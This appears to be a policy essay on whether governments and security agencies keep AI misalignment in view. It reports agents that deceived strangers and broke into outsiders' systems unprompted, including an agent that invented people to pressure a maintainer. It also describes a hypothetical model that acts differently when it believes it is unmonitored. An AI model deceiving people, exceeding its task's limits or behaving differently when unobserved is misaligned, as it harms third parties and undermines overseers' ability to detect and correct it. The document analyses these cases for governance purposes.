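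A model's skill at hacking is separate from its willingness to hack without permission. The order would cover a very capable model that always followed its instructions, but might not cover a less capable one that deceived its users. The order's other measures also concern people. Trump told agencies to strengthen their networks and protect American technology from theft, and told the attorney general to prioritize cases against anyone who uses AI to break into computers. If an AI agent broke in on its own initiative, prosecutors would first have to find a person whose use of it amounted to a crime.

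Still, the order doesn't stop evaluators from studying behavior during those 30 days, though they have less time than officials first proposed. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a lobbying firm's comparison of the texts, found that a draft from May allowed 90 days, while some in the industry wanted 14. Some officials had compared the planned oversight to the agency that approves medicines, but Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* notes that both versions rule out mandatory licensing.

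Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic's two most advanced models. A speaker in the debate transcribed by Westminster Brief said Anthropic had less than 90 minutes to make Mythos and Fable unavailable to anyone who was not an American citizen. Anthropic withdrew both models and restored them on July 1.

The government had shown that it could stop a deployment almost immediately, which is the kind of authority covered by the third check. But it restricted access by citizenship, and whether a model is misaligned doesn't depend on the user's citizenship. Such controls can even hinder research on misalignment. Unless Anthropic could make exceptions, the ban would have shut out AISI's evaluators, most of whom are presumably not American. In July, AISI ran its hacking exercise, in which a Mythos model took most of the actions against outsiders.

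Neither of the June measures required anyone to find out how the models would behave unsupervised. The measures may still have been sensible, because a model that can find and exploit software flaws is dangerous in the hands of a hostile state, and giving defenders early access helps them prepare.

### After the models got out

The incidents of summer 2026 are the hardest case for the prediction that security institutions will look for an adversary first, because they involved no adversary. Models from several companies had entered outsiders' systems during tests. *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (Taylor, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Taylor, who had set up the American center and now runs an AI company, called for public, standardized tools to test AI systems. Officials could have treated the incidents as ordinary network failures, and some of the evidence supported that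 view, since Anthropic had traced its own cases partly to a contractor's misconfigured test environment.

In October, the American agencies NIST, NSA (an intelligence agency) and CISA (which defends civilian government networks) went further. Their joint *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant "uninstructed actions" that compromise the limits its operator has set or the operator's ability to oversee it. An action counts as uninstructed only if neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" directed it.

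The definition fits AISI's exercise well. No one instructed the agent to invent people to pressure a software maintainer, and doing so broke at least the implicit limits of its task. An agent under a hacker's control would not count. The definition may also miss quieter failures. In the earlier hypothetical case, an air force's model clears faulty aircraft when inspectors are unlikely to check. The model does its assigned task, though badly and selectively, and breaks through no barrier, so its operator might never report a control incident.

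The agencies also do not explain why an agent would act this way. They attribute what is new about these incidents mainly to agents' autonomy and advanced hacking skills. Those explain how an agent could get into someone else's network, but an agent with both could still stay out. In September, Anthropic had also named misalignment in its second account of its own cases.

The ten recommended practices reflect this partial diagnosis. They include monitoring agents for unexpected activity, securing the monitors themselves, keeping evidence, shutting down undesired activity and notifying the government. These steps would be useful even without hostile people, so they pass the second check. But none of the ten headings mentions retraining the model, and the advice in the recovery heading is to "verify and strengthen containment" before the agent resumes work. A company could repair the test network,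 follow that advice and restart a model that is as reckless as before.

In *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, Verma (2026) argues that the companies moved quickly to lock agents down after the summer, but that the ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace. The agencies' advice on monitoring addresses part of her complaint, but all ten practices are voluntary, and CAISSI, one of the three bodies behind them, had no permanent leader a month later. The Atlantic Council's *AI is sprinting past human control. Can testing and evaluation catch up?* (2026) had already argued in September that advanced AI was exposing the limits of both testing and American governance.

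Heads of state also adopted the language of control that month, in a joint statement titled "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". Brakel (2026) responded for the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, in *We must pressure AI companies*. He wanted immediate limits on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build more capable successors. By then, advocates and governments disagreed less about whether control was a problem than about what to do.

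Burnham's announcement on November 30 shows the same gap. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), he proposed four guardrails for an international agreement. The first is that AI should do what people want, and that people should be able to notice when it goes wrong and intervene. This is close to a plain-language definition of alignment and oversight, and it doesn't mention an enemy. Burnham put this idea first, whereas Kyle left it for the end of a letter.

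The firmest measures in the same announcement, however, concern attackers. After an apparently AI-assisted attack on the pensions ministry, Burnham ordered an investigation and a review of every department's defenses. A bill before Parliament would require essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours and would raise fines. He asked AI developers to be open when their own systems go wrong and sought an international agreement on such cases. His government had just budgeted another £500 million for AI-powered cyber defenses, for protecting schools, hospitals and councils, and for testing advanced AI, but the announcement does not give the share for testing.

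AISI is due to publish details of proposed international standards before a G20 meeting in Miami, and these may show how much of the first guardrail survives. People who work on misalignment will help write the first draft of the standards, whereas community mediators lost control of their program when official rules began to define it.

### Remedies in bills and defense laws

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, comes closest to an enforceable remedy. As the publication Transformer described it in December 2026, the draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government block dangerous models. It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. This liability would directly address misalignment, since developers would have to pay even if no hostile person was involved. A company that expects to pay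 for an agent's break-ins has a reason to change how it trains the agent, not just where it tests it.

If Congress passed the draft unchanged, the law's text would satisfy all three checks. But only one Republican backs it, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start. The evaluators would also answer to a regulator in the Commerce Department, so the law would leave open whether a defense or intelligence agency had to accept their findings about its own systems.

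Congress sets policy for the American military in annual defense authorization acts. Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board can waive the department's own rules but not a statute, so a testing requirement in one of these acts would be harder to remove. The act for fiscal year 2026 requires the department to develop security requirements for AI suppliers, covering dangers such as theft and tampering. It also creates a team to assess the models the department uses and a committee of senior officials to plan for much more capable AI. The previous year's act declares that AI should not weaken the requirement for human action in carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

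The assessment team and the committee could consider misalignment, and the nuclear provision protects human control whatever the cause of a failure. But none of these provisions gives an evaluator the power to stop a deployment because a model behaves differently when unmonitored. The provisions on theft and tampering fit the existing work of security staff, and the more general ones let officials decide how much attention misalignment gets.

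### Did AI safety groups empty the engineers' words?

This reference has mostly been about whether security institutions change what advocates tell them. Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue instead that AI companies and AI safety groups changed the meanings of terms they borrowed from safety engineering, and so weakened the standards that protect soldiers and civilians. They call this "safety revisionism".

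Khlaaf and West begin their history with Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the atomic bomb and then on commercial nuclear power. Starr divided the work between experts, who measure how likely a technology is to kill people, and the public, which decides through democratic institutions how much of that risk to accept. For nuclear power he proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, comparable to the routine risks of daily life. Khlaaf and West object that AI developers now do both jobs, since they build the systems and choose the level of danger at which they would stop.

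In engineering, a safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. Somebody has to decide what counts as acceptable before the argument begins. Khlaaf and West point out that Google DeepMind's safety framework instead uses a safety case to help set that target. They also criticize companies for promising that models will not "strategically undermine" safety measures without saying what that means or how often it may happen.

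Khlaaf and West make a similar complaint about "red-teaming". In cybersecurity, a red team stages an attack to see whether an organization notices and responds. AI companies use the term for prompting a model until it produces something harmful, then adjusting its safeguards. Khlaaf and West say that engineers would call this stress testing, and that it proves little unless somebody has specified what the system is for. Regulators, for example, certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements, not vehicles in general.

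Khlaaf and West's charge is largely convincing on the meaning of the words. An official who hears "safety case" may assume that a model has met a military standard when it has met only a developer's own target. But the charge fits some groups better than others. Khlaaf and West cite articles coauthored by Anthropic's chief executive and by the head of the Center for AI Safety for the claim that an arms race justifies looser standards. ControlAI, by contrast, wants to ban superintelligent AI, so it can hardly be trying to speed up military adoption. Khlaaf and West also acknowledge that some researchers have tried to make safety cases for general AI systems more rigorous, but they find that this work still lacks a numerical limit on risk.

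Khlaaf and West's claim that borrowed terms weakened the Pentagon's standards is harder to support. If it were true, those terms should appear in the reasons the Pentagon's leaders give. Hegseth's public strategy doesn't mention safety cases or red teams, or use the word "safety" at all. He wants fewer tests because he believes the country is in a race. Khlaaf and West also blame that belief, but a defense secretary could decide that a rival is catching up without the influence of AI safety groups.

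They have somewhat better evidence from before Hegseth's strategy. Task Force Lima, a Pentagon group created to determine how to evaluate general-purpose AI models, took the companies' approach of measuring broad capabilities. A unit for "rapid user-centric experimentation" then replaced it. This suggests that the companies' methods had reached the department by then, though it does not show that safety groups brought them there. Khlaaf and West criticize AISI for a similar approach. Their employer, the AI Now Institute, objected to AISI's new name on other grounds. The *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* described AISI's partnership with the defense laboratory as a turn toward military use of advanced AI.

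Another part of Khlaaf and West's argument is now out of date. In 2025 they treated talk of models' autonomy and intent as speculation that distracts from real hazards. A year later, agents were deceiving strangers and entering other people's systems without being told to, and the NSA had helped define a category for such cases. Yet the incidents also support their call for ordinary engineering. Engineers doing a traditional hazard analysis would have asked what happens if a supposedly isolated test network turns out to be connected to the internet.

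Their preferred remedy is to set numerical limits on failure, which would make vague promises easier to check. The scale they reproduce grades protective systems by how often they fail when needed, from between 1% and 10% of the time at the lowest grade to at most 0.01% at the highest. In AISI's exercise, an agent acted against outsiders in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%. The comparison is rough because AISI combined seven models and had switched off some safeguards, but it shows how far such agents are from the standard for critical equipment.

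Showing that an agent had met the highest grade would be much harder. Testers would need about 30,000 independent trials without a failure to be 95% confident that the failure rate was below 0.01%. Even that would prove little about the model's behavior in service if it could recognize the trials. Khlaaf and West are right that the public should help decide what level of safety is enough, but a limit is useful only if engineers can tell whether a system meets it. To do that for misalignment, engineers need some of the research on models' aims that Khlaaf and West distrust.

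### Which predictions held?

The table applies the survival test to the main institutions and measures. It covers only what they have made public.

| Institution or measure | Names misalignment? | Remedy aimed at it? | Means and authority? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Yes | Yes, research on alignment and control | Money and staff, but no power to stop a release |
| CAISI, later CAISSI | Not in 2025; describes uninstructed conduct in 2026 | Partly, monitoring and shutdown | Voluntary advice |
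| NSA | Not in the June order; describes uninstructed conduct in October | Partly, the same advice | Can designate models, but for their hacking ability |
| Department of War | Unclear | None in the public strategy | A board with power to waive tests |
| June export controls | No | No | Strong, but applied to users' citizenship |

The prediction that adversaries would come first held up well. Kyle's announcement named only dangers for which people would be to blame, and Burnham's firmest measures were against attackers. Trump's order dealt with hackers and thieves four months before American agencies published advice on AI systems acting without instructions. The prediction that institutions would avoid remedies that restrain the institutions themselves has also held so far. The Department of War went further than expected by setting up a board to remove restraints.

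Two predictions were less accurate. The first was that officials would keep using the advocates' words after losing interest in the substance. Instead, both governments took "safety" out of their institutes' names, while the substance lasted in Britain and partly returned in the United States. The second was that recognition of misalignment would lag well behind the evidence. Authority to act on the October advice has lagged, but the advice itself came about 11 weeks after Anthropic disclosed its first cases, which is quick for a document that three agencies had to agree on.

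Vocabulary is the weakest explanation for these results. Kyle and Lutnick adopted very similar security language within four months of each other, but their institutes went in different directions. If the language had decided the outcome, both institutes would have dropped misalignment. The terms probably did affect the details. The October advice builds on existing cybersecurity standards, which helps explain why it offers much on containment but little on training.

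Elections explain more of the difference in 2025. Lutnick served a new administration that presented AI safety as a cover for regulation, while Britain's government had not changed. American politics may still have influenced the British institute's new name, though not what it studied. Kyle announced the name days after Vice President Vance told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future.

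The summer's incidents are the best explanation for why American agencies described uninstructed conduct in October 2026, after the administration had ignored it in June. An election cannot explain the change, because the same administration was in office both times. The type of event also seems to have mattered. Officials wrote rules about access and hacking skill when they were alarmed by what models could do for hackers, and they wrote advice about models acting on their own after models had done so. Political opposition to regulation may then have kept that advice voluntary.

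What an institution learns from an event also depends on its staff, however. AISI already employed people who studied control and alignment when its exercise went wrong, and they examined the agents' conduct as well as the network. An agency with only network specialists might have found the open connection, closed it and recorded the matter as solved. Differences in staff could therefore explain some of what looks like the effect of elections or events, and two countries are too few to separate the three effects.

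## What could keep the concern intact?

Advocates cannot control when incidents will make officials take misalignment seriously, but they have more say over who works inside an institution, who criticizes it from outside and what its contracts require. Four arrangements might help: outspoken outsiders alongside quieter insiders, separate organizations for separate roles, terms that each side can interpret in its own way, and expert evaluators outside government.

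### Outspoken outsiders

An official may find a request for better tests more reasonable after hearing someone else demand a ban on AI agents. The sociologist Herbert Haines studied this possibility in a 1984 article on the funding of the civil rights movement. He used the term "radical flank effect" for the help or harm that a movement's radicals do to its moderates. In *Radical Flank Effects*, he treats a group as more or less radical depending on how legitimate its goals, rhetoric and tactics seem to outsiders.

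In a later book, Haines compared the outside income of seven civil rights organizations, from the moderate National Urban League to the radical Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee (SNCC). The moderates' income generally rose from 1957, while SNCC's fell after 1965. Haines concluded that the radicals had helped increase the moderates' income. He also thought the radicals had helped moderates win civil rights laws, because Congress met old moderate demands during a crisis in which many Black Americans seemed to be rejecting gradual reform. Morgan (1990) objected in *An Imperfect Assessment of Movement Flank Actions* that 46% of the income data was estimated or missing, and that Haines had not made clear how he chose the seven organizations.

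Historical records also leave the direction of causation uncertain, since a group may turn radical because its moderate rivals are winning. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) avoided this problem with two experiments on 2,772 people. In the first, participants read about an animal rights group that wanted either better conditions on farms or an end to all use of animals for food. The group either marched peacefully or blocked traffic and threw animal blood on delivery trucks. All participants then read the same description of a second, moderate group. Radical tactics by the first group raised support for the second from 5.01 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale. In the other experiment, on the climate movement, radical tactics raised support for the moderate group by a similarly small amount, from 69 to 73 out of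 100.

A radical agenda had no such effect. In the animal rights experiment, it cut support for the group that held it from 4.46 to 2.53 and made no measurable difference to support for the moderates. This is discouraging for AI safety because groups such as ControlAI and PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause in building the most capable systems, differ from insiders mainly in their demands. The experiments did not cover bargaining, though, so an official facing a serious demand for a ban might still agree to a test instead.

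More disruptive tactics could easily backfire. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement and Climate Mitigation Policies* reports an experiment with 8,001 French citizens, in which such tactics reduced support for climate policies and did not help a moderate group. In five of the six studies in *The activist's dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020), people's negative reactions to extreme protest also reduced their support for the movement's central cause. Chamberlain and Madsen (2025), whose review Climate Matters summarizes in its *Study of the month*, found both helpful and harmful effects and considered harm more likely when radicals use violence.

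Simpson and colleagues add that opponents may be able to reverse the benefit by convincing the public that radicals and moderates are one group. Opponents of AI safety advocates already have some material for this argument. In April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Police arrested a 20-year-old man who, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, had posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server. PauseAI condemned the attack and all violence, but a hostile official could still bring up the attack whenever anyone proposes slowing AI down.

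Keeping some distance from advocacy groups may protect moderates. Maxime Fournes of PauseAI says that people like Yoshua Bengio deliberately stay apart from its advocacy to preserve a middle-ground position, which leaves PauseAI with less visible support.

A better reason to have outsiders is that they keep the original claim in public view. Someone who isn't seeking a contract can go on making it, and anyone can compare it with what the insiders now say. That comparison is useful even if it doesn't make any insider look more moderate. Holdo argues that an institution may have its own reasons to leave such critics independent. But the outsiders get fewer meetings and may lose donors to the moderates, as SNCC perhaps did.

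### Why scientists founded separate groups

American scientists who opposed government policy in the 1950s and 1960s faced a related problem. Members of their professional societies held many different political views, and the scientists' technical advice carried weight partly because they seemed neutral. Kelly Moore's *Organizing Integrity* (1996) examines how activist scientists responded by founding public interest groups, so that the societies did not have to take sides. Moore's book *Disrupting Science* compares three episodes between 1945 and 1975 in which scientists formed organizations to promote different public roles for themselves, amid disputes over science's ties to the military.

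The same division could protect research on misalignment from a client's priorities. The hypothetical safety group that gave up its investigations when a ministry cut its fee could have moved them to a second organization. The original group would sell routine evaluations, and the second would investigate unintended aims and publish what it found. The ministry could then pay less for evaluations without ending the investigations, and a critical report would not put the original group's ten salaries at risk.

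The second organization would need $1.92 million a year to run eight investigations at $240,000 each. Donors have their own priorities, so an organization that is independent of the government can still lose control of its agenda. In *The Price of Civil Rights*, the political scientist Megan Ming Francis connects the NAACP's shift from fighting racial violence to fighting segregated education with the preferences of its biggest funder, the Garland Fund.

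*Doing good while doing science* (Moore, 1993) examines how three such groups fared: the Scientists' Institute for Public Information, Science for the People and the Union of Concerned Scientists. Their ability to adapt and survive depended on repeated, routine exchanges with other people and groups. Those exchanges depended on choices made within months of each group's founding. This finding is awkward for anyone who wants an organization without clients, because a regular buyer is one of the easiest routine relationships to establish. A misalignment group might do better to promise a regular report to several universities, journalists and legislators, so that its survival doesn't depend on any one of them.

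A separate group can also prepare for a time when officials are more willing to listen. In their 1974 book *Advice and Dissent*, the physicists Joel Primack and Frank von Hippel describe how Bo Lundberg, a Swedish aviation expert, and others criticized supersonic airliners for years with little apparent effect. When the environmental movement grew in the late 1960s, it adopted the issue, and the documentation was already complete. Von Hippel and Primack (1972) had argued from several cases that a few scientists can influence federal policy if they are persistent and skillful and circumstances favor them. These cases were chosen because outsiders succeeded, so they can't show how often persistence works, but they suggest that a group should finish its work before the public becomes interested.

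Separation also has a less obvious drawback. Professional societies could stay silent about the military once activists had somewhere else to go. A ministry's evaluators might likewise come to see misalignment as the other group's job, and newer staff might never hear the case for worrying about it. Exchanging staff for a few months each year would reduce that risk, though the ministry's secrecy rules might make it difficult.

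### Terms that each side can read differently

People can work together without agreeing on why. In 1989 the sociologist Susan Leigh Star and the philosopher James Griesemer published a study of the early decades of the Museum of Vertebrate Zoology in Berkeley, California. Joseph Grinnell, its director, wanted evidence about how animals adapt to changing environments. Annie Alexander, the amateur naturalist who paid for the museum, wanted to preserve a record of California's vanishing wildlife. Trappers wanted money or something to trade. They could all cooperate over the same animal specimen.

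Star and Griesemer called something a boundary object if different groups could each use it in their own way but still recognize it as the same thing. A boundary object can be a specimen, a map, a form or a concept, so a term such as "assurance" could be one.

Suppose an intelligence agency and an AI safety group agree to log every "unauthorized action" by the agency's AI agents. A counterintelligence officer sees such an action as a possible sign of an intruder, while a researcher sees it as a possible sign that the agent has an unintended aim. Both need to know what the agent did, what instructions it had and who had access to it, so they can start work without settling their disagreement. In the first year they log 200 actions. They trace 150 to badly written permissions, 38 to employees who gave improper instructions and 2 to an intruder.

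That leaves ten actions with no known cause outside the model. The officer wants to close these cases because nobody broke in. The researcher thinks they are the main reason to keep the log. The shared term made it possible to collect all 200 records, but it also hid the disagreement until the first ambiguous case. If nobody has agreed how to handle such cases, the officer will probably prevail because the agency owns the system.

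Grinnell gave collectors precise instructions for preserving specimens and recording where and when they had caught them, because a skin without that information was of little use to his research. A trapper could follow the instructions without caring about evolution. The log could work the same way if its form had a category for "no cause found outside the model" and required someone to examine the model's behavior before closing the case. The officer could still believe that most incidents involve intruders.

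An important weakness of the analogy is that Grinnell ran the museum and could write the instructions, whereas AI safety advocates are usually closer to the position of the trappers. They can use a flexible term safely only if they write part of the form. Otherwise, the flexibility mostly benefits the host institution, which can satisfy the agreement while interpreting the term as it always has.

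### Evaluators outside government

Anton Leicht had earlier doubted that a new name could rescue AI safety policy. In August 2026, he argued in *Locked Down* that security agencies would take more control of AI whether or not advocates wanted it. *Locked Down* accepts that the security risks are real. When officials ask whether someone could steal a model or remove its safeguards, companies can offer only probabilities, which will not satisfy an alarmed government. Leicht wanted to keep the resulting power from concentrating in the intelligence agencies.

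Leicht worries that secrecy reinforces itself. Once information is classified, an intelligence agency can say that only its own staff understand the problem, and outsiders can't check. He proposes building up third-party evaluators before this happens. If they are better than the NSA at testing models, the NSA can no longer claim to be the only competent body. Civilian agencies with little money could also rely on the evaluators' findings, and some officials would be glad to have fewer AI problems to handle themselves.

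Outside evaluators could help a concern about misalignment survive, because they can employ people who study what a model was trying to do as well as how it got into a network. Leicht notes that two such organizations, METR and Redwood Research, had the task of examining what went wrong at OpenAI after the Hugging Face incident. He expects many people in AI safety would have felt much worse if an underequipped intelligence agency had done it.

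But skill may not be enough to overcome secrecy. The NSA's assessments of models are classified, so an outside evaluator could be excellent at detecting deception and still not know what had worried the agency. Evaluators with clearances could find out, but might then be unable to publish. Leicht cited CAISI, the American AI testing center, as a civilian body that regained favor through competence. The center has since stopped publishing its research, so the example looks weaker than it did in August.

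Dependence on clients is a separate danger that a competitive market could make worse. Suppose each evaluator has a 20% chance of giving a faulty agent a clean report. If the developer quietly hires three evaluators and publishes only the best report, its chance of getting a clean one rises to about 49%, assuming the evaluators' mistakes are independent. With five evaluators, it rises to about 67%. This can happen even if every evaluator is honest, and those who want repeat business would also have a reason to be lenient.

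Evidence from pollution auditing suggests that different payment rules can help. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned auditors to some plants, paid them from a central pool and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants they audited reduced their pollution. The researchers changed several rules together, so the overall result does not show which one mattered most. Measuring smoke is also much easier than finding an unintended aim in an AI system. Still, a regulator could assign AI evaluators, pay them from a levy on developers and require publication of every report it could safely release.

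Government funding does not necessarily silence a group, either. *Does Government Funding Suppress Nonprofits' Political Activity?*, by Chaves, Stephens and Galaskiewicz, found no such effect among the American nonprofits it studied. But probably few of those nonprofits were judging products their funder badly wanted to use, and an AI evaluator would face the most pressure when doing that.

Evaluators also need access to the models. Leicht likes the example of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American transport accidents and can demand evidence but does not regulate the industry. He would prefer third parties with similar powers. If they lacked such powers, a developer could punish a critical evaluator by refusing access to its next model, even if somebody else paid the evaluator's fee.

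### Plain speech and everyday concerns

Advocates could also say openly that advanced AI might kill everyone, rather than translate the concern. This avoids the inconsistency Leicht saw in renaming it and makes clear how serious they think the danger is. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, da Rui and Fournes argue that a civic movement could make efforts to govern AI much more likely to succeed, and that people worried about extinction have neglected the work of building one.

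The message can reach people. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that ControlAI's YouTube videos got a total of just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026, while one paid collaboration with a video creator got 1.6 million and a sponsored episode of the science program SciShow got 1.8 million. It is less clear whether the message moves them to act. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a forum post, cites a randomized trial of 3,467 British adults by Social Change Lab in March 2026. Human extinction was the least mobilizing of the AI harms tested, with a score of 14 out of 100.

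That agrees with the earlier message tests on the public, but officials may respond differently. Plain speech about extinction has another problem in a security institution, because it describes an outcome without giving a cause. An officer who accepts that AI could kill everyone may think first of a terrorist with an engineered virus. An advocate worried about misalignment has to add that the danger could arise with no hostile person involved.

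Other advocates want to build public support on concerns people already have, such as jobs, children, surveillance and data centers. In March 2026, a protest in San Francisco against the AI race drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, according to Transformer. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First told the publication that conversations about extinction would not bring hundreds of people to a protest. He called the everyday concerns symptoms and said the disease was a small set of billionaire investors and executives with no guardrails. On this view, advocates who won't work with larger constituencies will have no power when Congress acts.

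In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, Leicht fears that a broad movement would drop its concern about catastrophic risk to please its members. He adds that useful policies change with the technology, while a movement needs fixed demands. His fear seems justified for some demands. A town might block a data center because of its water use, then approve it once the company pays for a new supply, without anyone having asked how the models trained there behave.

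Popular support could nevertheless help win a statutory testing requirement, which the Pentagon's Barrier Removal Board could not waive. Legislators are more likely to pass one if voters care, even if those voters do not understand how a model might recognize a test. But someone who does understand this has to help write the bill, or the resulting law may be strong but address a different problem. Public pressure and inside work can therefore complement each other.

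### A check on briefings and contracts

An advocate can adopt another institution's goals without being deceptive. In *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, Whittlestone recommends proposals that reduce AI risks and "genuinely" serve other political goals, but warns against presenting safety policies under false pretenses. Advocates can apply a similar standard to their own work by checking whether a final briefing or contract still contains the concern that prompted it.

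Before the first meeting, the advocate writes down the cause and the remedy in two plain sentences and gives them to a colleague who will not take part in the negotiations. When the document is ready to sign, the colleague looks for both. The words may change as long as the meaning remains. For a ministry that wants to buy an AI agent to manage supplies, the comparison might look like this:

| | Written beforehand | Weak final text | Stronger final text |
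|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | Training may have given the agent an aim nobody intended, which it pursues when it appears to be unmonitored | "The agent must resist manipulation by hostile actors" | "The supplier must address unintended conduct by the agent, including where no attacker is involved" |
| Remedy | Compare its conduct in disguised and open trials, and retrain or withhold it if the two differ | "The supplier must provide assurance of reliable performance" | "The evaluator will run disguised and open trials, and the ministry will not deploy the agent until the evaluator accepts any difference as harmless or corrected" |

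The weak version replaces the cause with an attacker and the remedy with a general promise. A supplier could meet both requirements with good access controls and ordinary test results. The stronger version also uses the ministry's vocabulary, but it would still make sense if the ministry had no enemies. It also specifies who can delay the deployment, because otherwise the ministry could run the trials and ignore the results.

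If the cause or remedy is missing, the colleague should go back through the drafts to find when it disappeared. A ministry's lawyer may have cut a sentence because it was vague, in which case a clearer one might be acceptable. Sometimes the advocate will have removed it before the ministry saw the document, expecting an objection nobody had made. When the contract comes up for renewal, the colleague should repeat the check against the original two sentences, not the previous contract. Otherwise, several small changes could pass unnoticed.

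The check covers only written documents, and a ministry can sign a good contract and then fail to enforce it. An advocate may also have sound reasons to accept a document that fails the check, such as a fee that keeps a group of researchers employed. The group should then tell its board and donors that the work does not address misalignment, and decide who will do the work that does.
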